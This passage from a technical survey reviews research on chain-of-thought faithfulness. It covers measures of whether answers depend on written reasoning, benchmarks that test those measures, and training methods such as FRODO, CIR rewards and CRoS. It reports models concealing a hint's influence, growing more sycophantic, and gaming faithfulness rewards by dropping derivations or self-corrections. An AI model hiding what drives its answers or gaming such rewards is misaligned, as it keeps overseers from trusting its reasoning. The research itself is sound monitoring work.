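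To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions from GPQA where a hint had changed the answer. A panel of four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures and the separate model's uncertainty also ranked Qwen as more faithful. Masked necessity gave the opposite ranking, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answer probabilities less than DeepSeek's.

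Jia and colleagues treat this reversal as a bias in the masked measure, but it may be a correct result. If a model writes "The hint says B, so I'll choose B", blocking the answer position from attending to that sentence leaves the hint in the prompt, and the model may still choose B. Reasoning that openly follows a hint can therefore have low necessity. A model that writes a long argument for B without mentioning the hint may depend more on what it wrote.

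Gradients measure the effect of a small change, so they can't show what would happen if the reasoning disappeared and the model had to use the prompt alone. The scores are also sums over tokens, so longer reasoning tends to have a larger share of the total. If every token had the same gradient, 100 reasoning tokens after a 100-token prompt would have half the total, and 900 would have 90%. A comparison between models that write at different lengths needs to separate this effect of length from real differences in dependence.

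Another problem with the masked direct effect appeared in a model trained to repair code. The effect depended strongly on the model's uncertainty about its answer, but did not consistently rise or fall as that uncertainty grew. The gradient version changed more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore use gradients as their main measure when they test training methods.

### Whether mentioning a hint is a fair standard

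Ranking two models in the expected order is limited evidence for any measure, because a random score would do so half the time. The difference in scores between the models is statistically significant, but its cause could be something other than faithfulness, such as length. Comparing a dozen models would be more informative.

Rates of acknowledgement also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of responses acknowledged the hint in the model's thinking, but only 28.6% did so in the answer text. Young also cites an earlier comparison of three ways to classify the same 10,276 responses, in which the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed little more than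 by chance.

The 35-point gap between Jia and colleagues' two models is larger than that, so the order is probably right. It is doubtful, though, that the order of acknowledgement rates should match the order of dependence. A model can report a hint that it read directly from the prompt, and it can depend heavily on an argument that never mentions the hint. Hint mention is a fair standard for judging a measure of honest reporting, but using it to judge a measure of necessity can mark a correct result as wrong.

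### Removing knowledge from the weights

Unlearning changes the model's weights, so it removes the targeted knowledge whether or not the model writes any reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning key steps often changed the answer. When the models wrote new reasoning afterwards, it supported different answers, which suggests that unlearning changed more than the choice of a letter. The steps that mattered did not match well with what people consider plausible reasoning.

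The training lowers the probability of the words in one step while trying to keep the model's other outputs the same. Two controls test how well this worked by measuring how far the step's probability fell and how often the model kept its answers to other questions. Zaman and Srivastava's results for Gemma-3-4B on OpenBookQA without hints show how strongly the outcome depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

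| Learning rate | Fall in the step's probability (%) | Answers to other questions kept (%) | CoTs counted as faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 14.7 | 98.9 | 43.3 |
| 0.000005 | 31.0 | 94.3 | 56.7 |
| 0.00001 | 52.0 | 88.2 | 83.3 |
| 0.00003 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 100 |

At the highest rate shown, every CoT counts as faithful, but the model also changes about 30% of its answers to other questions. Zaman and Srivastava followed Tutek and colleagues' rule of choosing the rate that removes the most while leaving at least 95% of the answers to other questions unchanged. This rule makes the test usable, but the score still depends on the chosen strength of unlearning.

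Counting a CoT as faithful if *any* step changes the answer also raises the chance of a positive result from general damage alone. With the professor hint, Gemma kept 97.0% of its other answers on OpenBookQA, and the test counted 13% of its CoTs as faithful. If the damage from forgetting a step had a 3% chance of changing an answer, a five-step CoT would pass about 14% of the time, so damage may account for Gemma's entire score. Llama-3.2-3B's 94% on the same questions is far too high to explain this way, since that model kept 97.9% of its other answers.

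The test changes knowledge in the model's weights, which the model needs less when the prompt suggests an answer. This may also explain Gemma's fall from 43% without hints to 13% with the professor hint, but the explanation is tentative because the samples differ.

The method doesn't suit every task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that steps in mathematics and code consist largely of numbers and operators that the model uses in many other contexts. Suppressing the number 12 to remove one step of Ann's problem could disrupt many unrelated calculations.

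### Testing the measures on edited models

To score a measure, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by changing what a model believes. They pair an explanation that fits the edited belief with one that doesn't, though both lead to the same answer. Their "diagnosticity" score is the share of pairs in which the measure correctly scores the fitting explanation higher, so random ranking without ties would give 0.5.

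An early version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* reported these scores, with Qwen2.5-7B before Gemma-2-9B in each cell:

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
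| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |

On fact-checking, the filler-token test was the best of these for Qwen and the worst for Gemma, where it usually scored the wrong explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but never far above chance. The published version ranks filler tokens best overall. The kind of filler may explain part of the change, since Zaman and Srivastava's later paper cites the benchmark as finding that a single "..." is more reliable than repeated dots.

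Measures that recorded only whether the answer changed did much worse than those that used probabilities. For filler tokens on fact-checking, Qwen's score fell from 0.82 to 0.008, probably because the answer usually changed for both explanations or for neither, so the measure could not rank them. This matters for the hint study above, which uses the yes-or-no version of the filler test.

The benchmark also depends on the edits. If an edit works, the model should predict the fitting explanation better than the other one. This was almost always true for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, so the labels behind the analogy scores may be wrong. Most experiments made the edit by placing the new belief in the prompt. When the researchers changed Qwen's weights instead, filler tokens scored 0.46 on fact-checking. A measure can therefore rank explanations well when the relevant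 knowledge is in the context but fail when it is in the weights.

### Testing the measures on labelled reasoning

Another approach uses tasks whose outputs reveal some of the steps the model must have carried out. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used such tasks to label 3,066 reasoning chains from ten models. Most measures did little better than chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure for whole chains had an AUC of 0.70, and the best for single steps had an AUC of 0.59. Neither worked well in the other setting.

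Human labels gave an even stranger result. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected human judgments of whether individual chains were faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with a text-edit measure that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness, but its AUC was 0.349, well below chance. The average scores were:

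| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Correct answers with faithful reasoning have the lowest average. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, while an answer that rests on a rationalization may need every sentence of it. Working out the answer again is another example of the backup path. The measure detects how strongly the answer depends on the text, and that dependence can be weak because the model is capable.

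Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion on responses where a hint had changed the answer without the model mentioning it. This label doesn't depend on human judgment, so mistakes by human labelers, who can't see the model's computation, don't explain the inversion there. But the label still identifies incomplete reporting, for the reasons above, and an answer can depend on reasoning that is incomplete. The inversion therefore doesn't show that the measure fails to detect dependence.

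Much of the other measures' apparent success came from the link between wrong answers and unfaithful labels. About 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, and calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, at least as good as any measure based on edits or text structure. Among wrong answers alone, Angdembay and colleagues could not detect any of these measures doing better than chance. A language model that read the reasoning did better, with an AUC of 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Its judgments were scored against those of people who had also read the text, so part of its advantage may come from applying similar criteria for faithful reasoning.

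### Removing concepts shared by two ways of answering

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test whether the internal features active after a model has reasoned also support the answer it gives without reasoning. They run the model with and without reasoning, and use a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at the answer position into features. Using the same autoencoder for both runs avoids the mismatched feature numbers that may have affected Chen and colleagues' experiment. They then remove the features active in both runs from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

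The overlap between the two runs was generally high, but it only weakly predicted this causal effect. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was about 54% instead of 50%, a relative increase of 8%. Two runs can therefore share internal features that do not decide the answer. The shared features that did affect the answer were not always visible in the written reasoning.

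Removing an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues matched the size of the change. But removing the direct run's most active features had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones, so features that are both shared and strong may matter mainly because they are strong.

The test also doesn't establish that the model uses its written reasoning. It intervenes at the answer position in a run where the model wrote no reasoning, and it includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. Like unlearning, it checks whether two ways of reaching the same answer share something. The result also depends on the layer. Effects generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers, but they were high across most layers in Qwen3 and concentrated in a few in Llama-3.1-8B. If only one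 layer is tested, the choice of layer could therefore determine which model looks better.

### Whether improvements carry over

If several measures capture the same property, training a model to score better on one should also raise its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this in a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled several reasoning chains for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model on the best chain or on the contrast between the best and worst. They then scored the trained model with the other measures. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

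| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text-edit measure | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-edit measures and one based on input importance, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The same measures, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One text-edit measure | Other text-edit measures, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One text-edit measure | Other text-edit measures, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

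Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target for training because its benefits carry over more consistently to other measures. These counts barely support that, since training on text edits improved the unlearning score in 83% of cases and training on unlearning improved the other scores in 85%. The LogiQA count also leaves out one training setup that performed badly, and if all five missing results from that setup had been negative, the 85% would be 78%. Two measures, early answering and filler tokens, give better support, as they improved in all 11 cases after training on unlearning.

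The text-edit measures agreed less among themselves. Training a model to react to added mistakes made its paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A paraphrase should not change the answer, while a mistake, a cut (early answering) or a row of dots (filler tokens) should. A model that becomes more sensitive to any change in its text will therefore score better on those three tests and worse on paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues also merged versions of Llama trained separately on early answering and filler tokens. This raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 but moved the paraphrasing score from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal of zero.

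Several measures can improve together without tracking the same thing. The text-edit scores measure how far the answer's probability falls after an edit, and it can fall further when the model starts out more confident. Training raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so confidence may have risen as well. Some models also learned to write reasoning that agreed better with their answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a spa trip" as a way to improve health while writing that spas might not do so in general. Afterwards, it wrote that a spa trip involves rest, which is good for health. The new reasoning is better for readers, but it could still be a justification for an answer the model already had.

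### What to test next

A further test can usually distinguish between the possible causes of a contradiction. The table lists the main patterns of contradiction, including those between text edits and activation patching.

| Contradictory results | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The text omits a hint, but pasting it after the plain prompt raises the hinted answer | The hint shaped the argument, and the model used the argument | Replace the argument with an equally plausible one for another option, keeping the hint |
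| The text omits a hint and has little indirect effect, but the answer follows the hint | The answer position reads the hint directly, or hidden states at the reasoning tokens carry it | Put the same text after both prompts and swap the states at its tokens |
| The indirect effect is negative | The text argues against the final answer, or makes little sense after the other prompt | Check which option the text supports and how probable the text is after each prompt |
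| Filler leaves the answer unchanged, but unlearning a step changes it | The direct answer uses the same knowledge as the text, or unlearning damaged the model | Unlearn unrelated steps to the same degree and compare |
| A text edit changes the answer, but a state patch does not | Earlier layers already copied the information, or the original words remain readable | Replace the keys and values at the reasoning tokens in every layer |
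| A state patch changes the answer, but a text edit does not | The states hold work that the text omits, or the patch caused general damage | Use two runs with identical text and patch control positions after the question |
| The reasoning has a large gradient share, but blocking it changes little | The prompt is a backup, or long reasoning inflates the share | Block the hint and the reasoning separately and together, and compare texts of equal length |
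| Removing steps changes wrong answers more than right ones | The model can work out the right answers again | Compare equally difficult questions and insert steps that support another answer |
| Sensitivity to mistakes improves, but stability under paraphrase gets worse | The model reacts more to any change in wording | Make paraphrases and mistakes that change the same number of words |

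## Training on altered reasoning

A model trained on questions, correct reasoning and correct answers can do well without using the reasoning, because the question alone often determines the answer. One remedy is to train the model on the same question with different reasoning and require a different answer, so that the question is no longer enough to predict the required answer.

### FRODO

Paul and colleagues introduced this approach in FRODO, alongside their measurements of direct and indirect effects. FRODO consists of two small language models, one that writes the reasoning and one that uses the question and the reasoning to give the answer. For training, a larger model, GPT-3, supplied correct chains, counterfactual chains that lead to another answer, and irrelevant chains.

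The writing model learns through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. If x is the question, r⁺ a correct chain and r⁻ a counterfactual or irrelevant one, the loss is

−log σ( f(x, r⁺) − f(x, r⁻) )

Here f measures how much more probable the model makes a chain than it did before this stage of training, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correct chain.

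The answering model sees each question with both correct and counterfactual reasoning. For the question about Poseidon and Vulcan, a made-up pair of training examples might be:

| Question (x) | Reasoning | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan? | Poseidon is a god of the sea and Vulcan a god of fire (r⁺) | no (y⁺) |
| Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan? | Poseidon and Vulcan are both gods of the sea (r⁻) | yes (y⁻) |

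Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- standard loss = −log P(y⁺ | x, r⁺)
- counterfactual loss = −log P(y⁻ | x, r⁻)
- margin loss = max(0, 1 − IE), where IE = h(x, r⁺, y⁺) − h(x, r⁻, y⁺)

The function h gives the logit of an answer, so IE is the indirect effect of the reasoning on the logit of "no". The margin loss reaches zero once the counterfactual reasoning lowers that logit by at least 1. (The paper prints the loss as max(0, IE + 1), which would push the effect down. Its stated aim requires the minus sign.)

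Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.8 after the correct reasoning and "yes" a probability of 0.3 after the counterfactual reasoning. The standard loss is 0.22 and the counterfactual loss is 1.20. If the logit of "no" is 2.0 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.4 and the margin loss is 0.6. The counterfactual loss is the largest of the three, so training mostly pushes the model to answer "yes" when the reasoning supports it.

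A model that ignored the reasoning would give "no" the same probability, p, in both rows. Its standard and counterfactual losses would add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is at least about 1.39, so a model can get a lower total only by using the reasoning.

The model can still use the question too, because x appears in every loss. On a yes/no question, it could work out the right answer from the question, detect that the counterfactual reasoning is false, and give the opposite answer. It would then use the reasoning only to determine whether to flip its answer. The question can also influence the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. FRODO makes the question insufficient on its own but leaves open the direct path from question to answer. A later method, CASE, tries to block that path.

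### What FRODO improved

Paul and colleagues say FRODO improves accuracy by 2–3 percentage points over ordinary training on reasoning, but the gains in their detailed results average about 6 points, ranging from 1.4 to 17 across four base models and four sets of questions. Models trained on one set of science questions also did 2–3 points better on StrategyQA, which they had not seen in training.

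The paper also reports a 4.5% improvement in "robustness". This is the indirect effect measured with GPT-4's reasoning, so a more robust model loses more accuracy when it receives counterfactual reasoning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the loss in accuracy grew from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics. Removing the counterfactual loss from training reduced this gain more than removing the margin loss did.

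But FRODO's model was also more accurate, so its accuracy could fall further. On StrategyQA, accuracy was 65.1% with ordinary training and 82.1% with FRODO, and the fall is about 49% of that accuracy in both cases. On QuaRel, it is 35% for ordinary training and 33% for FRODO. Accuracy with GPT-4's reasoning may differ from these figures, but it's quite possible that FRODO made the model better at the tasks without making it depend more on its reasoning.

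### Penalizing an unchanged answer

FRODO needs a second chain and a second answer for each question. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, need only an edit. During training, another model alters an operation in the reasoning, for example by changing a minus to a plus. If T is the original text, T′ the altered text and X the question, the loss is

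task loss − λ × KL( P(answer | T, X) ‖ P(answer | T′, X) )

The model therefore lowers its loss by changing its answer probabilities after the edit. The KL term never stops rewarding further change, unlike FRODO's margin, and it does not specify what the new answer should be.

On GSM8K, edits to the reasoning changed 22.4% of correct answers after ordinary training and 85.1% after training with this method, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. Kinds of edit not used in training changed 64–76% of correct answers, so the model learned more than a response to particular symbols.

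Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact and let the model continue. They keep the continuations that make the original answer less likely, and train the model on the text after the inserted fact. After this training, replacing a step lowered the answer's log-probability in Mistral-7B on GSM8K by an average of 1.71, compared with 1.16 before. This is equivalent to dividing the answer's probability by about 5.5 instead of 3.2.

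Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral scored 41% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for a version trained only on answers, and the published error ranges do not overlap. They also append the correct answer to the highest-scoring continuations, even though the inserted fact may have led the reasoning to a different answer. Where it did, the example would work against the method's purpose by teaching the model to ignore what it has just written.

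### What rewards for correct answers do

AI companies mostly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that reach correct answers more likely. The reward does not measure whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the effect with a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning after k of its T tokens and record the probability, pₖ, that the model then gives to its original answer. With the full reasoning, the probability is p_T. The score is

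CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, each distribution has two outcomes, that the model gives that answer or that it doesn't. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match and about 0.28, using natural logarithms, when they are 0.2 and 0.9. CIR is 0.14 if the answer's probability stays at 0.2 for the first half of the reasoning and at 0.9 for the rest, and zero if it is 0.9 throughout.

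They also measured sufficiency, which is how often a second model reaches the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem from the ReasoningGym collection.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, Llama's reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

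These models probably didn't need the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to answer directly. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about 5 points better than the model trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, it did 18 points worse.

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on competition maths, where CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The difference is again most likely due to difficulty. Rewarding right answers also rewards using the text when the model can't reach those answers without it, but does nothing to preserve the model's dependence on the text when it can.

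Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and conclude that only models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning use their steps. Their best example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which changed its answer 88% of the time when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

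There are good reasons to doubt this result. When o4-mini received the review with only one sentence of reasoning, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between two options would repeat it about half the time, so many of the replies probably contained no answer that the program could read. The other main examples are two models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, without further reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty classified one of xAI's models as lacking reinforcement learning partly because of how it behaved, which makes the argument circular. They also cite the benchmark RFEval, which found that rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points.

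Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies for low dependence. The simpler is to train the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and used o3-mini's solutions with the final answers removed. Without them, CIR ended at about 0.05. With 2 or 8 solutions it ended at 0.18–0.28, and with 64 or 512 at about 0.4. Accuracy also rose from about 30% without solutions to 50–63% with the larger sets.

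The other remedy adds CIR or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. This method needs no expert solutions, but it can't teach a model a task that the model almost never solves.

### Rewarding steps that change the answer

Basu and Chakraborty propose Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR), a reward for individual reasoning steps. During training, they drop a random step. The model gets a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't.

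Basu and Chakraborty tried CoSR on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with only 200 maths problems. The average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correct answers alone. But the two methods optimize different rewards, so the higher reward doesn't show that CoSR improved anything else. They did not measure step dependence after training, although CoSR is meant to increase it.

They also describe a version with a "formal safety certificate" that is meant to preserve dependence. It requires

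V = average KL( P(answer | all steps) ‖ P(answer | one step removed) ) ≥ −0.05

A KL divergence is never negative, so every model meets this condition, even one that ignores its reasoning. The measured value of V was 0.0000035, so removing a step had almost no effect on the answer probabilities. This is evidence that the method did not succeed.

Even a well-tested version would have trouble with redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model can often recover the right answer from other steps after researchers alter an important one. CoSR would penalize the important step in those cases. It would also penalize a second calculation that confirms the first, since removing either one would not change the answer.

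Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, use step importance more cautiously. They apply unlearning to one step at a time, keep the preceding text fixed, and measure how much the model's confidence in an answer changes. They then train a second model to predict which steps have large effects. During reinforcement learning, unimportant steps in correct solutions earn less credit, and important steps in those solutions are exempt from the length penalty.

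This reduced average response length by up to 62% and raised average accuracy by up to 8.4 points. The adjustment applies only to correct solutions, and the model receives no reward for changing its answer after an error. Because the aim is to shorten the reasoning, these results don't show that the answers came to depend more on it.

### When following the reasoning is a mistake

A model trained to follow its reasoning more closely will also follow that reasoning when it is wrong. In the made-up FRODO example, the model must answer "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "no". Akter and colleagues present a similar example as a success. After an edit turns a subtraction into "20 + 8 = 12", an ordinary model still answers 12, but theirs answers 28, which is wrong if the question calls for subtraction. In Paul and colleagues' measurements, GPT-4 had a lower indirect effect because it tended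 to correct altered steps, and these methods would train that tendency away.

FRODO's design partly explains this, because the writing model is supposed to produce correct reasoning. But when Paul and colleagues checked 100 of its chains by hand, only 77% were relevant on QuaRel and 59% on OpenBookQA. An answering model that follows whatever reasoning it receives has no way to reject the irrelevant chains.

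Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested how several dependence rewards affect a model. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, adding each reward to the reward for correct answers. "Early answering" rewards the model when its answer changes after its reasoning is cut short, and "adding mistakes" rewards it when its answer changes after an error is inserted into the reasoning. CRoS, their own method, rewards reasoning that supports the answer less well when its steps are in the wrong order.

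| Training | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Average length (tokens) | Sycophancy (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 1,331 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8 | 1,890 | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| With early answering | 34.2 | 350 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| With CIR | 34.2 | 316 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| With adding mistakes | 43.0 | 754 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| With CRoS | 46.8 | 1,762 | 21.8 | 34.0 |

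Every dependence reward increased sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a suggestion, which here was a hint at a wrong answer. Rewarding sufficiency instead left sycophancy at 10.6%. The models trained for dependence were also less likely to decline unanswerable questions than the one trained on correct answers alone. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning will carry an unsupported answer from the reasoning into its reply, and that this may be unavoidable.

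Basu and Chakraborty found the same tendency when they compared 11 existing models, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

A model can also raise its score by changing what it writes, without changing how it uses its reasoning. Suppose it reaches the answer a fifth of the way through its reasoning and spends the rest checking. With the probabilities from the earlier example, CIR is about 0.06. If the model reached the decisive step 90% of the way through instead, CIR would be 0.25, although the answer would depend on the same step in both cases. Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted one sentence that revealed the answer at different points in otherwise identical reasoning, and found that the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the sentence's position.

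Training exploited this weakness more crudely. Only 27% of chains explicitly derived the final answer after training with early answering, and 30% did after training with CIR, compared with 74% for CRoS. If the chain never derives the answer, the model has to guess, and its guess may change wherever the experimenter cuts the text. With the adding-mistakes reward, the share of chains containing words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%, presumably because a model that corrects planted errors loses the reward.

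This outcome doesn't always happen. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on only one of the two puzzles, adding CIR to the reward for correct answers raised accuracy on new tasks from 39.2% to 43.4%. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also found that the CIR reward increased the number of concrete steps.

CRoS gives the model no incentive to leave things out, because shuffling keeps every step. It had the best accuracy in the table and the highest rate of acknowledged hints. But a fixed copy of the starting model calculates the reward, so CRoS favours reasoning whose order mattered to that copy. The trained model could earn the reward even if its answers don't depend on the reasoning it writes.

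The acknowledgement rate covers only cases in which the model followed the hint, so it also needs to be read with the sycophancy rate. If the sycophancy rate measures how often the model followed the hint, the CRoS model did so without acknowledging it on roughly 14% of questions, compared with 11% after training on correct answers alone and 8% before training. A person monitoring the model would see more honest admissions but would also miss more cases in which a hint influenced the answer.

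To distinguish useful dependence on reasoning from uncritical acceptance of it, researchers could test a trained model on two kinds of altered reasoning. When the question and the reasoning change consistently, the answer should change with them. When the reasoning contains an error that is evident from the question, the model should point it out and keep the right answer. Rewarding any change in the answer does not distinguish these cases. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts's counterfactual simulation training (2026), as Basu and Chakraborty describe it, instead rewards reasoning that helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions.

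## Training that blocks the direct path from question to answer

The methods that train on altered reasoning let the model see the question while it answers, so the model can always go back to the question. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested models on tasks where they write an intermediate structure before answering. The models' answers usually agreed with the structure they had written, but the models often failed to update their answers when the experimenters edited it. A second group of methods is meant to prevent this by limiting what the model can read when it answers.

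What the model can read determines which of the three paths from question to answer stay open. As before, f gives the hidden states at the reasoning tokens and g gives the answer. The symbol ∅ stands for a missing question.

| What the model can read when it answers | Answer | Open paths |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (an ordinary model) | g(Q, f(Q, T)) | words, hidden states, direct attention |
| The reasoning tokens' original states (an attention mask) | g(∅, f(Q, T)) | words, hidden states |
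| The reasoning text by itself (a text bottleneck) | g(∅, f(∅, T)) | words |

Suppose Ann pays with a 20-dollar note and the model has written only "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars". With a text bottleneck, the model can't compute her change of 8 dollars, because the sentence doesn't mention the note. With an attention mask, it still could if the hidden states at that sentence hold the value of the note. A third approach restricts the model only during training and leaves all three paths open afterwards.

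### Answering from the text alone

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024), Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues built a text bottleneck into reinforcement learning. In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning text. The results below come from a revised version of the paper.

The model reads the question and writes reasoning of limited length. The program then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning. The reward is

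R = ln P(answer | reasoning) − ln P₀(answer | reasoning₀)

where P belongs to the model in training, and P₀ and reasoning₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 after the new reasoning, and the frozen copy gives it 0.15 after its own reasoning, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

For each question, the model writes several chains, and the program turns each reward into a standardized score, A = (R − average) / standard deviation. The loss for one chain is

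loss = −A × ln P(reasoning | question) − A + 0.1 × KL(new reasoning ‖ original reasoning)

The first term makes above-average chains more likely. The second trains the model to predict the answer better from the chain it has just written, which is possible because the same weights produce both. The KL term keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would have written. The frozen copy's score is the same for every chain on a given question, so it cancels out of A and doesn't affect training.

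Viteri and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they trained an unrestricted version in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the Markovian model lost than the unrestricted one when they corrupted the reasoning.

| Task | Untrained (%) | Unrestricted (%) | Markovian (%) | Extra loss from corruption (points) |
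|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |

Much of the rise from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K probably came from the model learning to finish and state the result within the 100 tokens that Viteri and colleagues allowed. In the patching experiments of Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, the same model solved 84.6% of these problems with ordinary written reasoning, and its solutions averaged about 180 tokens. On one problem about the weights of two frogs, before this training, the model got only as far as the equation 10x = 120.

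The comparison with the unrestricted model is fairer, because both had the same limit. Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but they rose slightly on ARC-Challenge and fell by 13.2 points on MMLU. The drop on GSM8K may have more to do with the training recipe than with the bottleneck. When Viteri and colleagues removed the second term of the loss function, the Markovian model reached 62.2% on GSM8K, within the margin of error of the unrestricted model's score, but its accuracy on the 15-number sums fell from 98% to 81%. The recipe also doesn't suit every model. Training raised Qwen3 4B's score on GSM8K from 13.0% to 71.6%, but the trained model solved only 0.5% of the sums.

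*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a method that never hides the question. The method adds a faithfulness reward based on a group of "listener" models that receive the reasoning. When training combined this reward with one for correct answers, the correctness reward stopped improving.

### What corrupting the text can show

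Viteri and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 100% of the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end. They take the Markovian model's larger losses as evidence that it relies more on its reasoning.

Much of the difference follows from how the comparison is designed. If an experimenter deletes all the reasoning, the Markovian model has nothing to read, while the unrestricted model still has the question. The Markovian model must then do worse on any task where the question helps. The test confirms that the bottleneck works, but it doesn't show that training changed how the model uses reasoning when it can also read the question. An experimenter could test this by giving the trained model both the question and corrupted reasoning, then checking whether its answer still follows the reasoning.

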